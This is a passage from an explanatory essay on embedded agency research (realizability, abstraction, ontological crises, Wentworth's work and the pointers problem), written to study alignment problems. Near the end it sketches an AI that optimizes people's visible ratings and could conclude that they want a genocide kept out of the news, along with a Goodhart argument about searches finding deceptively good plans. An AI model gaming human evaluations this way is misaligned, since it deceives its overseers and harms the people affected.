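If a hypothesis starts with a weight of one in a thousand, the agent's total loss can never exceed that hypothesis's loss by more than 6.9 points, however long the agent runs.

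This limit compares the agent only with its own hypotheses, which may all be wrong. If they are, according to MIRI's *Embedded World-Models*, the web version of this part, the agent's beliefs may oscillate forever, its probabilities may not match how often things happen, and its estimates of averages may be arbitrarily bad. It may also misjudge causal structure and *latent variables*, the quantities in a world-model that explain the agent's observations but aren't observed directly.

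A fair coin can cause several of these failures. Suppose the agent considers only two hypotheses: the coin lands heads 60% of the time, or it lands heads 40% of the time. Each head multiplies the odds in favor of the 60% hypothesis by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. After 10,000 flips, one side will often be ahead by about 100, which makes the odds roughly $4\times10^{17}$ to one, so the agent is almost certain that the coin is biased toward that side. But in an endless run of fair flips the lead changes sides infinitely often, so the agent keeps switching between near-certainty in one false hypothesis and in the other. When it is nearly certain, it gives the favored side a 60% chance on each flip, though that side comes up only half the time.

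The failure with latent variables matters most for goals about the world. Suppose the vacuum cleaner's hypotheses include dirt but not shadows. When a table leg casts a dark stripe on sunny afternoons, the robot's best explanation is that a stripe of dirt appears at three and vanishes by five. This may predict the camera images very well, but the robot will scrub a clean floor whenever the shadow appears. A limit on prediction loss, which helps if the robot's goal is about the images, therefore doesn't guarantee that the robot will achieve a goal about the floor.

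AIXI's hypotheses are all computable, but MIRI points out that AIXI can predict well without assuming that the world is computable, because the limit on its loss holds relative to every computable predictor. No similar result covers its actions. One proof that AIXI acts optimally assumes that the environment is drawn from the distribution AIXI uses, so the result nearly restates AIXI's definition. Another covers a version of AIXI that acts partly at random, and it assumes that a computer with a source of random bits could run the environment. Nobody knows how well AIXI would act without realizability.

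### A forecast that its readers falsify

Making the agent larger does not always restore realizability. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone who has to map the final route of a road that is still under construction. The builders will see the map and build the road to prove it wrong, which makes every possible map false. An early version of the text included the remark that a map inside the world "may implement some function". Demski clarified the point in a revision announced in MIRI's *September 2020 Newsletter* (2020). According to *Updates and additions to “Embedded Agency”*, the line now reads "different maps create different worlds".

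This is an example of *diagonalization*, which means constructing a case that a given procedure must get wrong. Suppose that each morning a Bayesian forecaster publishes the probability that the builders will turn east that day. The builders turn east if the published probability is below one half, and west otherwise. The forecaster therefore never gives the actual outcome a probability above one half, and loses at least 0.69 points a day.

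If the forecaster's hypotheses had included the builders' rule with a prior weight of one in a million, the forecaster's total loss could never have exceeded 13.8 points, because the rule predicts every turn correctly and so has zero loss. But the forecaster's loss passes 13.8 points on the twentieth day. A smaller weight would raise the limit, but the loss would still pass it on a later day. The forecaster must therefore have given the true rule no weight.

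Knowing more physics would not help. Ismael, in *The Open Universe*, describes a machine that is supposed to answer any question of physical fact. Someone asks it whether the answer it is about to display is "no". Either answer would be wrong, "yes" because the machine has not displayed "no", and "no" because it has. The question is one of physical fact because it is about the machine displaying an answer, which is a physical event.

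In most machine learning, assuming realizability may be unrealistic but isn't contradictory, whereas in games it can be. Two people playing rock-paper-scissors cannot both predict each other better than chance and both act on their predictions to win. Game theorists resolve this with a *Nash equilibrium*, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. In rock-paper-scissors, each player picks each move with probability one third. But the equilibrium only specifies what the players should expect of each other, not how they could learn it.

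The reflective oracles in MIRI researchers' variant of AIXI make such learning possible because they answer at random when any definite answer would be false. Suppose the builders ask an oracle whether they are more than 50% likely to turn east, then do the opposite of what it indicates. If it answers "yes" half the time, they turn east half the time, and at exactly 50% the oracle may give either answer. This works only because the builders react to the random answer, since if they could read a published figure of 50%, they could still turn west every day.

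Demski and Garrabrant wanted a theory of rational belief for embedded agents with foundations as strong as Bayesian theory has for Cartesian ones. A commenter on *Embedded World-Models* doubted that this was a reasonable goal. Under theories like Solomonoff's, an agent should search a set of practical strategies and follow the best one, but searching the whole set is not itself a practical strategy. Any agent that someone can build is just one member of the set. A strong chess player might make the same moves as someone who consulted every other player and weighted their advice by past results, but is not even approximately doing that.

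Another commenter replied that nobody can search a whole game of chess either, yet programs play well by searching a few moves ahead and estimating the rest. The first commenter answered that there are many ways to approximate an ideal, and knowing the ideal isn't enough to tell which of them work well. For example, ten terms of one well-known series for π give 3.04, while ten terms of another give 3.1418, and the value of π does not explain the difference.

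This is a good objection to treating AIXI as a guide to design. Demski and Garrabrant accept part of it, since they say embedded agents must solve problems "different in kind" from approximating AIXI. They also say the answers they want need not be programs anyone could run, because the aim is to understand what such an agent is doing.

### Wings and atoms

An agent that can't model everything in detail has to model most things coarsely. An engineer thinks about an airplane's wings when working on aerodynamics, and about atoms when working on the chemistry of its fuel. Yudkowsky had written in 2015 that a realistic diamond maximizer would need a map with multiple levels like these, and that nobody had proposed a way to do probability theory with one, even given infinite computing power.

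Three years later, Demski and Garrabrant still found no good account of this in standard probability theory. They compared the situation to having several networks of variables that describe the world with varying accuracy. Because its processing power is limited, the agent has to use the less accurate networks most of the time and decide when to switch to a better one. It also has to translate between the networks, which don't line up exactly and may contradict each other.

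For example, a coarse model might give a wing a 99.9% chance of surviving a flight, while a detailed model of the metal around one rivet implies a 95% chance. Bayes' rule can weigh rival hypotheses, of which at most one is true, but these models are both meant to describe the same wing at different levels of detail. Checking the coarse figure properly would require modeling the whole wing in as much detail as the metal around the rivet. The disagreement may just reflect the roughness of the coarse model, or one of the models may need correcting.

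People who build large simulations face this problem too. A commenter on *Embedded World-Models* cited Paul Davis's research at RAND on combining military models. Davis warned that the components of complex models usually serve particular purposes and rest on context-dependent assumptions, some of them unstated.

### Crises at the level of tables and chairs

Demski and Garrabrant treat ontological crises as a special case of this mismatch between models, in which things the agent values turn out not to be part of a better model. They add that everything humans value seems to exist only in high-level models. People don't define a friend or a kitchen in terms of quarks, so physicists could replace quarks with something else in their theories without changing what anyone wants.

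This fits Dai's observation that learning physics did not cause a crisis for people. It also suggests why AIXI-atomic's diamond goal is so fragile. The goal refers to carbon atoms and the bonds between them, so a discovery about what atoms consist of can affect it directly. The vacuum cleaner's goal was about rooms and would have survived any discovery about atoms, but the software update removed the rooms. Demski and Garrabrant mention this type of change only in a footnote, where they say they would like to be able to describe what happens to values if the high level changes radically. Dai's worry about copied and merged minds involved a similar change, and the survey offers no method for dealing with it.

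The survey gives a reason for ontologies to change, whereas de Blanc simply assumed that his agent would come to prefer a new one. AIXI has all its hypotheses from the start and only changes their weights, but an embedded agent uses coarse models that are all false in some respect, so it has to keep inventing new ones. Ontology changes are therefore a normal part of learning, and most will have nothing to do with fundamental physics. A goal would need to survive many translations between ontologies, and small errors could add up.

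However, large agents can have ontological crises too. AIXI-atomic had unlimited computing power, but its goal still stopped corresponding to real diamonds. Limited size explains why real agents should expect repeated crises, but it doesn't determine how to translate a goal. A translation method for an agent of unlimited size would therefore still be useful.

One commenter on *Embedded World-Models* suggested that an agent could preserve its values by keeping the model in which they were first defined and adding new models beside it. The vacuum cleaner would use its room map to judge outcomes and the surface points to predict them. But to judge a predicted outcome, it would have to convert the surface points into clean and dirty rooms, and this conversion is de Blanc's map $\phi$. The suggestion keeps the old goal defined but doesn't provide a way to find this map.

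### Decision theory among the four parts

*Embedded Agency* starts with decision theory, but Demski and Garrabrant insist that the four parts are aspects of one problem. Their examples support this. A world larger than the agent can contain copies of it, which leads to puzzles such as the prisoner's dilemma against a copy. Updateless decision theory works only if the agent's earlier self could foresee every situation. An embedded agent has to keep thinking of new possibilities, so its decision theory depends on how it builds world-models. It could try to learn the effects of its actions by sometimes acting at random, but the case for this also relies on realizability.

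World-models also depend on decision theory. The person mapping the road has to know how the builders would respond to a map that nobody draws, which is a counterfactual about the mapmaker's own action.

Ontology also matters in robust delegation, because a successor has to respect the goals of a less intelligent agent that may not be using the right ontology. Demski and Garrabrant compare this to helping a toddler whose aims make sense only within its own picture of the world. They see no deep difference between building a successor that shares one's goals and keeping one's own goals stable over time, since an embedded agent's future self is just another part of its environment. Carrying a goal through an ontological crisis is therefore also a delegation problem.

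Demski and Garrabrant describe their four parts as largely a "refactoring" of Soares and Fallenstein's agenda, a reorganization of the same problems, but they emphasize a different motive. The 2014 agenda listed things that would be valuable to understand for aligning AI, whereas Demski and Garrabrant present a single mystery about how agents inside the world can work at all. Their practical worry is that developers will build powerful systems while still using the wrong basic concepts.

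Decision theory is thus one part of a shared problem, and the text gives little support for treating it as the root. Demski and Garrabrant close by listing, in order, what nobody yet understands how to do, which is to think about a world larger than oneself, predict the consequences of actions, know what one wants, and reliably produce actions that achieve it. Each step assumes some progress on the one before, but they do not claim that solving any one would solve the rest. Wentworth, by contrast, argued the following year that many of these problems reduce to abstraction.

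## Wentworth's 2019 case for putting abstraction before decision theory

In 2019 Wentworth responded to Demski and Garrabrant's survey, *Embedded Agency*, with an essay. He claimed that the problems of embedded agents mostly reduce to problems of abstraction, and that solutions to the rest would probably "drop out naturally" from a good theory of abstraction. He aimed to explain this intuition, not prove it. *Embedded Agency* begins with decision theory, but Wentworth began with world-models, because an agent smaller than its world has to do everything else with an incomplete model.

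### Six questions about maps

Wentworth calls a world-model a *map* and the world it describes a *territory*. A street map of New York leaves out potholes, power lines and building facades, but it still gives the right distance between two museums. It answers some queries about the city reliably and others not at all. Wentworth lists six questions that a theory of abstraction should answer first:

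| What is given | What to find | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A way of making maps | The queries its maps answer reliably | Watch a cartographer at work and infer that the map will show distances but not potholes |
| How a map corresponds to its territory | A translation of queries from one to the other | "How far is Times Square from the Met?" becomes a length on paper and a scale |
| A territory | The queries that a much smaller map could answer | Trees are alike enough that something with bark and branches probably has leaves |
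| A territory and a class of queries | The smallest map that answers them | A map for walking distances can omit facades |
| A map and the queries it answers | The territories it might represent | Any city with the same streets, whatever pipes lie beneath them |
| Several maps that answer different queries | A consistent way to use them together | Builders need a street map and a water-main map to know where to dig |

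Wentworth writes that such questions address three of the survey's problems: the grain of truth, multi-level models and ontological crises. He doesn't say which question belongs to which problem, but some pairings are easy to see. The question of how to use several maps together belongs to multi-level models. An engineer with one model of a whole wing and another of the metal around a rivet is in the same position as the builders with their two maps.

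The grain-of-truth problem changes more, because Wentworth accepts that no small map can include the true world and asks which queries an incomplete map can still answer. The vacuum cleaner that mistook shadows for dirt had a map that gave correct answers about camera images but not about the floor. A theory that could identify this limit in advance would be useful even though every map the robot can store is false.

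Ontological crises correspond to translating queries from one map to another. A utility function can be treated as a query about how good a state is, so moving the vacuum cleaner's goal from rooms to surface points means translating that query. But in his question, Wentworth takes the correspondence between map and territory as given, and finding that correspondence is most of what ontology identification was about. The robot can't check its two maps directly against the territory, because it has only the maps and its camera.

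Wentworth returns to this difficulty when he discusses self-improving agents, a case he calls "hard mode". Such an agent states its goals in terms of an old, less reliable map. It has to work out whether they translate to the new map, and whether they ever made sense in the territory, with no outside view to check against. So translating a goal, which is one of his simple questions for an engineer who can inspect both the robot and the flat, becomes one of the hard ones for the robot itself.

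A commenter pointed out another difficulty, which is the computation needed to find the smallest map. In research on games with hidden information, finding a nearly optimal abstraction of a game typically takes at least as much computation as nearly solving the whole game. In a useful theory, maps would therefore have to be easy to compute as well as small.

### Maps that change the traffic

The six questions don't cover cases where the territory reacts to the map. Wentworth considers such reactions the biggest barrier to a theory of embedded world-models. His example is a traffic map that recommends the emptiest road to all drivers, who then fill it.

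Suppose two identical roads each take ten minutes plus one minute for every hundred cars. If the map sends all 1,000 drivers down one road, their trip takes twenty minutes, while the empty road would have taken ten. If it assigns each driver a road at random, with equal odds, about 500 take each road and both trips take about fifteen minutes. The map can then accurately show "fifteen minutes" for both roads. No driver gains by ignoring its advice, so this is a Nash equilibrium. MIRI's researchers had also used Nash equilibria to handle predictions that affect what they predict.

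However, an equilibrium requires a game with rules, and it isn't clear what the map's objective should be. Wentworth expected to find the answer in a theory of ordinary maps, which was one of his main reasons for starting with abstraction and treating embedded agency as an application of it.

### Why decisions would need abstraction first

His other reason comes from decision theory itself. Set out in steps, the argument is:

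1. To choose an action, an agent has to ask what would happen if it took actions that it may not take.
2. An embedded agent can only put these counterfactual queries to a map smaller than the territory.
3. The answers are useful only if changing something on the map corresponds to changing the matching thing in the territory. The map must therefore be a *causal abstraction*, meaning a simplified model that preserves what causes what.
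4. So a decision theory for embedded agents needs a theory of causal abstraction before anyone can state it properly, while a theory of abstraction doesn't need a new decision theory.

The agent must also find itself on the map, because it has to know which parts of the territory its own computations will change. Wentworth leaves open how the agent should treat copies of itself. He considers this a question for decision theory, which researchers could take up after they understand abstraction.

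MIRI's researchers disagreed about whether choosing an action requires counterfactuals. In *causal decision theory*, an agent chooses the action with the best causal consequences. In *evidential decision theory*, it judges each action by how good the world is likely to be given that it takes that action, which requires only ordinary conditional probabilities. Suppose the robot vacuum cleaner has a low battery on one morning in ten and goes to its charging dock on exactly those mornings. If the robot knows only this pattern, docking looks like bad news because it raises the probability of a low battery from 10% to 100%. In a causal model, docking doesn't drain the battery. But if the robot has already read its battery level, docking gives it no further evidence about the battery, and the two theories agree.

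Philosophers call this reply the "tickle defense". Scott Garrabrant used it in a 2021 conversation with Joe Carlsmith and Nick Beckstead of the funder Open Philanthropy. Rob Bensinger published the conversation as *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*. Garrabrant thought evidential decision theory was "obviously philosophically correct", as Bayesian reasoning is, but that embedded agents never meet the ideal conditions under which it works. He thought causal decision theory was closer to having a structure that can cope with this, and hoped that newer ways of describing agents would make the question disappear. If conditional probabilities turned out to be enough, an embedded agent would still need an abstraction, but its map would have to preserve only probabilities, not causes.

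The hardest step to deny is that an embedded agent's map is smaller than its territory. Wentworth allows one exception, a territory with so much symmetry that a short description captures all of it, and doubts that this applies to something like the atoms in New York's streets. But counterfactuals can cause trouble even when the map is complete. MIRI's agent that takes five dollars when it could have ten knows everything about its tiny world, so even a perfect theory of what to leave off a map would not help it. It fails because it reasons badly about an action that its own program rules out.

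The same difficulty affects the requirement that changes on the map match changes in the territory. In an online discussion of MIRI's decision theory, one participant described an agent whose program makes it turn left. The agent wants to know what would happen if it turned right. With the program fixed, in nearly all the physical situations where it turns right, its hardware has failed. An agent that imagined those situations might turn left to avoid a breakdown. It therefore needs a rule for which facts to hold fixed when it imagines a different choice, and the requirement that map and territory match doesn't supply one.

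Wentworth also concludes that decision theory depends on abstraction and not the reverse, but self-referential maps are an exception. Drawing one well, as with the map of the unfinished road, requires counterfactuals about the mapmaker's own action. A full theory of maps would therefore need part of decision theory, unless Wentworth was right that the rules for such cases follow from the theory of ordinary maps.

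The argument establishes that researchers can't describe how a real agent evaluates its options without saying how its simplified model relates to the world, so abstraction is necessary for embedded decision theory. It doesn't adequately support the larger claim that solutions to the other problems would follow once abstraction was solved. Wentworth excluded some problems from that claim, such as how an agent could make its code run faster or modify its decision theory, and expected most of these to be easier.

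### Why MIRI studied decision theory

In *Comment on decision theory*, Bensinger wrote that MIRI's researchers worked on counterfactuals, coordination and updateless reasoning because confusion about these topics revealed gaps in the general understanding of good reasoning. He said they were not trying to make sure that AI systems would be "decision-theoretic". This account differs from what Wentworth's proposal might suggest, which is that MIRI had considered decision theory the foundation of everything else.

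Wentworth compared the situation to building a machine that reasons with probabilities before anyone has worked out probability theory. Trial and error might succeed, as evolution did with humans, but the builders could not predict which designs would work or find the root causes of failures. Soares made a similar comparison with rockets. Designing one looks nothing like discovering the law of gravity, but engineers who know the law can plan ahead.

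MIRI's *Embedded Curiosities* (2018), the last part of the web series on embedded agency, gives both curiosity and AI risk as motives for studying the subject. On risk, it notes that developers want machines that solve problems as generally as humans do, and that a Cartesian theory is unrealistic for such machines.

Yudkowsky explained a more specific concern in a 2018 exchange with Michael Cohen. Suppose two agents can share ten dollars if one proposes a split and the other accepts it. An agent using logical decision theory might refuse any offer below $9.99. A causal decision theory agent that predicts this will offer $9.99 and keep one cent, because it sees no way for its present choice to affect the other's policy. Yudkowsky argued that self-improvement would not fix this weakness, since the agent would build successors that others could exploit in the same way. He compared decision theory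 to a utility function, because designers may want either one to have features that an AI would not develop for itself.

But Yudkowsky thought causal decision theory could be good enough for a first, limited AI that thinks only about a narrow task. He still wanted its designers to understand the better theory, so they would know which kinds of reasoning to keep the AI away from.

Cohen gave a better than 99% chance that an aligned superintelligence using causal decision theory would turn out well, though he agreed with MIRI on nearly everything else. He argued that the first such system could prevent any rival able to exploit it from arising. He wanted MIRI to shift its effort from decision theory to ontology identification, naturalized induction and goals about the environment, because he would be surprised if anyone could align a very capable AI without solving those problems. The case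 for prioritizing problems about world-models over decision theory therefore predates Wentworth's essay, and Cohen made it without a theory of abstraction.

A machine learning researcher in the discussion of Bensinger's comment argued more broadly that updateless decision theory and logical induction did little to explain game-playing systems such as AlphaGo, and he expected the same of the first powerful AIs. Another participant replied that older theories of probability, games and causal decisions had helped people build AlphaGo's successors, so newer ones might eventually help too. The same doubt applies to Wentworth's program, since a theory of abstraction also has to be developed before the systems it is meant to explain.

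### Demski's objections

Demski replied in the comments on Wentworth's essay that studying maps that don't affect their territory might lead to the right theory, but that considering self-reference from the start would rule out many tempting mistakes.

One such mistake concerns how to score a map. If a forecaster the public trusts announces that a bank is certain to fail, depositors withdraw their money, the bank fails, and the forecaster gets a perfect score. If the forecaster had announced a 10% risk, the bank might have survived, and the forecaster would then have lost about 0.1 points on Soares's measure. A scoring rule that works for weather forecasts would therefore reward this forecaster for ruining the bank. Demski pointed to work by the philosopher Hilary Greaves on this problem.

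Demski was more worried that self-reference might change what kind of thing a belief is. When nothing depends on what the agent believes, it is reasonable to treat statements as true or false and probabilities as degrees of uncertainty. A reflective oracle, however, uses probabilities because any definite answer would make itself false. He suspected that these two uses of probability might be fundamentally different, and that self-reference might likewise change what abstraction is.

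Wentworth agreed that this was the right problem to worry about but expected the answer to look like probability. He offered an example in which beliefs have to be random although nobody reads them. An agent rolls two dice, sees the result, and then wants to forget everything about the sum while remembering as much else as possible. Suppose it rolled a three and a five. A commenter worked out a method:

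1. Write down one possible roll for each sum from two to twelve, with the real roll in the place for eight.
2. Choose the other ten at random from the rolls with the right sum.
3. Give each roll on the list the probability its sum had before the dice were thrown, so that the roll for eight gets 5/36.

The agent then knows no more about the sum than it did at the start, but it remembers that if the sum was eight, the dice showed three and five. The random choice is essential because, if the agent always filled the unused places with the same standard rolls, a roll that differed from the standard would reveal the real sum. Wentworth took this as a sign that a theory of discarding information would lead to the key ideas before anyone introduced self-reference. The example shows that forgetting can require randomness, but it doesn't settle Demski's question of whether this is the same randomness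 a map needs when its readers react to it.

Demski acknowledged that Wentworth's strategy had precedents. Once researchers had met other requirements for logical induction, its good behavior under self-reference followed with almost no extra work. The philosopher Hartry Field had arrived at a theory of self-referential truth by studying vague words like "heap". But logical induction had required researchers to abandon standard Bayesian reasoning, and Field had given up classical logic.

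The discussion then turned to time. Wentworth pictured an embedded agent as one piece of a giant circuit, taking in information, calculating and outputting a single decision. Demski preferred to compare it to a flow through a fluid. He argued that an agent with limited computing power can't be expected to get any particular decision right, so a theory can only be used to judge whether the agent improves as it learns. He also thought that agents rarely exist without some learning process that produced them.

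His other reason was that the main problems concern continuity over time. He described existential risk from AI, the danger that it destroys humanity or permanently ruins its future, as a failure of robust delegation more than of decision theory or world-models, and added that subsystem alignment had a similarly strong claim. So a co-author of MIRI's survey placed the danger in how agents hand their goals on to successors, which includes how an agent carries a goal through a change of ontology. The history is therefore more complicated than MIRI betting on decision theory and Wentworth replacing it with abstraction.

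Wentworth accepted much of this but wanted to understand single decisions first. He argued that people could see that cats pursue goals, and what cats want, long before anyone knew about the evolution that produced them. He thought a theory of learning agents first needs an account of what the learning is supposed to produce. Demski answered that researchers had already studied the static picture much more, so the easier discoveries were probably elsewhere. He admitted that there was still no realistic static theory for agents that can't work out every consequence of what they know, and he encouraged Wentworth to continue if he was making progress.

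Ontological crises give some support to both Demski and Wentworth. An agent that makes one decision with one map can't have a crisis, because nothing replaces the map. Demski's picture therefore includes the problem from the start, while Wentworth's has to add it later. But de Blanc described a crisis as a relation between two fixed models, and someone who can't say when one fixed model translates into another is unlikely to be able to say so for a model that keeps changing.

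### Information at a distance

Wentworth pursued his plan with a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund in *Abstraction 2020*, a series of 26 posts "toward a theory of abstraction suitable for embedded agency". Many of the early posts deal with causal abstraction, including one that reviews definitions proposed by the computer scientists Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern. Only one post has decision theory in its title.

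*Abstraction = Information at a Distance* gives the series its central definition, which is that abstracting part of a system means keeping the information about it that is relevant to things far away and discarding the rest. An astronomer predicting the sun's path treats another star as a single point, because how matter is arranged inside that star makes almost no difference at such a distance. Someone driving from San Francisco to Los Angeles can plan the route through Los Angeles knowing only which highway they will arrive on and roughly when.

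Let $X$ be the thing to summarize, $Y$ anything far away from it, and $f(X)$ the summary. The summary is good enough for prediction if

$$P(Y\mid X)=P(Y\mid f(X))$$

The formula averages over variables near $X$, so they don't appear in it. Suppose a wire on a chip is equally likely to carry 0.0, 0.1, 0.9 or 1.0 volts. The next component treats anything below half a volt as a zero and anything above it as a one, then sends out a fresh voltage with its own small random error. The exact input affects the currents inside that component, but a wire on the other side of the chip depends only on the digit. The predictions for that wire are the same whether the first one carried 0.0 or 0.1 volts. The digit summarizes the voltage in one bit instead of two, without losing any information relevant to the distant wire.

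A planner needs more than predictions. Following the computer scientist Judea Pearl, Wentworth writes $do(X=x)$ for an intervention that sets $X$ to $x$ from outside and leaves the rest of the system to respond. The causal version of the definition requires that

$$P(Y\mid do(X=x))=P(Y\mid do(X=x'))\quad\text{whenever } f(x)=f(x')$$

Setting a wire on a chip to 0.0 volts has the same effect on the rest of the chip as setting it to 0.1 volts, so an engineer can plan in terms of zeros and ones. The same should hold when the planner intervenes on things far away, such as the route through Los Angeles.

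This condition is too strict for many physical systems if it must hold under every possible intervention. The equations for flowing water use the average density and momentum in each small region, and they would fail if someone pushed all the molecules of one region into a corner. Wentworth therefore considers a weaker condition, in which the intervention sets the system to a random detailed state compatible with the summary. This works for water because nearly all such states behave alike. It works less well for the agent on its way to the grocery store, because if the agent's program stays the same, most of the detailed states compatible with "turns right" involve a breakdown.

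In Wentworth's earlier account, one could choose the queries to suit the map. In his later account, distance determines the queries, regardless of anyone's goals. The advantage for the vacuum cleaner is that if the state of the kitchen affects the rest of the flat, any good model of the flat must contain some summary of it. The limitation is that this summary may omit the floor under the stove, which the manufacturer wanted clean, because it has almost no effect outside the kitchen.

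One commenter was puzzled by leaks such as Row Hammer, an attack in which a program reads one row of memory so often that it disturbs the charges in neighboring rows and changes the data there. The definition averages over likely nearby states, whereas an attacker looks for an unlikely one. A powerful agent that pursues a goal stated in terms of summaries might also find such unlikely states, much as a system that searches for the object a classifier rates most highly as a screwdriver tends to find the classifier's mistakes.

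A later post, *Abstractions as Redundant Information*, shows that defining abstraction as information that matters far away is equivalent to defining it as information that appears in many places. For example, someone can learn a gear's rotation speed from any one of many patches of its metal, then predict how the other patches move. This idea later led to natural latents.

### Finding agents in a causal model

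Wentworth argued in his essay that a theory of abstraction must be able to recognize agents. An AI asked to work out what a human wants has to find the human, and the human's own model of the world, among physical parts. Several posts from 2020 try to recognize agents within causal models. One is "(A → B) → A in Causal DAGs", where a DAG is a network of causes without loops. The formula describes an agent as something that takes a model of how actions $A$ lead to outcomes $B$ and returns an action.

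In a separate discussion in 2019, a commenter had warned Wentworth that a search of this kind would find too many agents. We can predict a person well by treating them as pursuing goals, but we can do the same for a person together with their phone, or for the person described in slightly more or less detail. Each version would give a different account of what the human wants.

Wentworth replied that concepts should be judged by whether they are self-contained as well as by their predictive power. The equations for flowing water are self-contained because they predict averages such as density in one region from the same averages in neighboring regions. Predicting an additional statistic, such as how lopsided the distribution of molecular speeds is, may require still more statistics, and leaving out the density in some regions makes the predictions fail everywhere. Wentworth expected the ordinary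 concept of a human with wants to be self-contained in the same way, with few close competitors, but he gave no example that included an agent.

*Motivating Abstraction-First Decision Theory* (2020) brings these ideas back to decision theory. To call a running program an agent is to keep the fact that its output maximizes some objective and discard how it computes that output. Wentworth uses a version of his definition for whole systems, under which the details of two distant parts must be independent once their summaries are known:

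$$P(X_1,X_2\mid f_1,f_2)=P(X_1\mid f_1)\,P(X_2\mid f_2)$$

Two stars meet this condition because an astronomer who knows their masses and positions can't learn anything about flares on one from flares on the other. Copies of the same program don't, because they share every detail of their code. Treating one copy as an agent by itself is therefore an invalid abstraction, and the agent's boundary has to include both copies.

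This gives the answer MIRI wanted in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the copies get two points each if both cooperate and one each if both defect. A single agent made up of both copies can only choose between these outcomes, so it cooperates. The argument needs no new principle about how an agent should choose. It replaces the question of whether a decision is optimal with the question of whether this part of the world can validly be described as an agent that maximizes a given objective.

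Wentworth listed two "glaring problems" with it. One is that the players' scores depend only on their moves, so it isn't clear why a correlation between the details of their code should matter to them. His best answer was that an agent should treat its own future output as unknown, in which case the shared code is evidence about what the other copy will do. But this brings back logical uncertainty, which he had hoped to postpone, and he called the state of the argument "kind of embarrassing".

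The other problem is that two programs might compute the same function without sharing any code, as two species can evolve similar eyes. Their details would be independent, so the method would treat them as separate agents even though they would always make the same moves. He deferred to Demski on this, who had argued that what matters is whether two agents' behavior is correlated for a reason.

A commenter objected to the whole approach on different grounds. A decision problem is addressed to someone, as in "you are in a room with two bills on the table." Wentworth was relating one outside description of the world to another, and the commenter doubted that either could contain the choice as it appears to the person making it. Wentworth answered that he had been trying to remove this first-person element. He wanted an interpretation of probability that doesn't start from anyone's beliefs,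 and he had begun to consider whether selection processes could ground utility maximization in the same way. He expected that to take months.

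## The pointers problem and eliciting latent knowledge

Wentworth wanted a theory for finding a human, and the human's model of the world, among physical parts. In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), he explained why an AI that had found both might still be unable to work out what the human wants. Human values depend on latent variables, the unobserved quantities in a person's world-model, and these may have no counterpart in the AI's model or in the world. Wentworth took the name from earlier posts by Demski. At the time, he considered the problem the main conceptual barrier to alignment, except for AI that only imitates people. Other writers still refer to the post, including in an August 2026 post on the field's open problems.

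### Values as functions of latent variables

The argument rests on four premises:

1. People care about the world itself, including parts they will never observe. Someone whose friend went missing ten years ago may want the friend to be living happily, and a comforting lie would not satisfy that wish.
2. People describe the world in terms of things they infer, such as trees, cars and other people. Even a perfect reasoner couldn't work out everything about these from the light that reaches someone's eyes.
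3. People's values take these inferred things as inputs, not a complete physical description. People had values before anyone had heard of quantum fields.
4. A different world-model can predict the same observations without containing the same inferred things.

An AI trying to help someone must therefore either use that person's model and inherit its mistakes, or use a better model in which the person's values may have no defined inputs. De Blanc's agent had the same problem with its own old and new models, but here one model belongs to a person and the other to an AI.

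Wentworth represents the person as an agent that chooses the action $a$ with the highest expected utility,

$$\mathbb{E}[u(X)\mid do(A=a)]$$

where $X$ stands for all the variables in the person's model, most of them latent. This is standard causal decision theory, and the agent also has a Cartesian boundary. The difficulty appears even in this textbook setting, so a better decision theory would not remove it. The expectation is only the person's estimate, and what the person wants is a high value of $u(X)$ itself.

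He also assumes that a person's model works like a program that computes a quantity only when needed. Under this assumption, people can care about strangers whose existence never occurs to them. An AI could not learn that they care by watching what they do, because their choices reveal only how much they value the things they expect to affect.

### Miasma and ghosts

Two models can agree on every observation and still have different latent variables. Suppose the people of a town have never heard of germs and explain influenza by miasma, a harmful vapor that sometimes fills a room. They believe that one party in ten has miasma, that each guest at such a party has a 60% chance of falling ill, and that the chance at other parties is 2%. An AI uses the same numbers but explains the illness by a virus that someone brings to one party in ten. If $x_i$ records whether guest $i$ falls ill and $z$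 is the hidden cause, both models have the form

$$P(x_1,\ldots,x_n)=\sum_z P(z)\prod_i P(x_i\mid z)$$

The townspeople's model and the AI's model both predict that a given pair of guests will fall ill together at about 3.6% of parties, six times as often as if their illnesses were unrelated. No one could distinguish the models using records of who fell ill. But the townspeople want rooms without miasma, a vapor that the AI's model does not include.

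Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) also discuss miasma as a borderline case in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC). If influenza spread at a party, they would want the AI to answer that miasma was present, because something real causes the pattern that the townspeople explain by miasma. If a poisoner made ten guests ill, the AI should answer that there was no miasma, although the townspeople would conclude that there was, because "miasma" should not mean just "whatever makes guests ill together". Christiano and colleagues consider the boundaries too fuzzy for a fair test of an AI and leave the details to philosophy.

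In Wentworth's example, a person wants ghosts to be happy, but ghosts don't exist, so the concept has no partial match of this sort. A commenter who had been working on the same problem argued that designers should not impose an answer, because what to do next depends on the person's own preferences. One person might drop the goal, and another might decide to honor the memory of the dead. Even a perfect method for matching concepts between models could only show that "ghost" has no match.

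Trees are a more promising case because they share a pattern that recurs in many places, and examining one tree helps to predict others. Wentworth therefore expects that even an alien with a very different world-model could recognize the pattern. He wanted a general account of when a latent variable corresponds to something in the world, and to what.

### Optimizing what people can see

Without such an account, an AI can end up optimizing people's estimates. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows people pictures from possible futures and asks them to rank the futures. In some, a genocide takes place in a country that the news rarely covers. People rank a future low if they see mass graves in a news picture, but otherwise they don't notice the genocide. The AI could conclude that they want mass killings to stay out of the news. Asking people to rank the AI's actions instead would require them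 to predict the results, and some actions may not fit their model of the world, just as genetic engineering would not have fit a premodern person's model.

*The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (2021) uses Goodhart's law to explain why a nearly correct measure of human values is seldom good enough. Under this law, a measure becomes unreliable once someone optimizes for it. Suppose one plan in a million is terrible but looks better to people than any good plan. Someone choosing among ten plans will almost never come across one. A system that searches a billion plans will find about a thousand and pick one of them.

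A reader of *The Pointers Problem* distinguished what a concept corresponds to from how to train an AI to act on it. Even if an AI's model contains trees, its designers still need a training signal that refers to trees rather than pictures of trees. ARC's report addresses this training problem.

### The diamond in the vault

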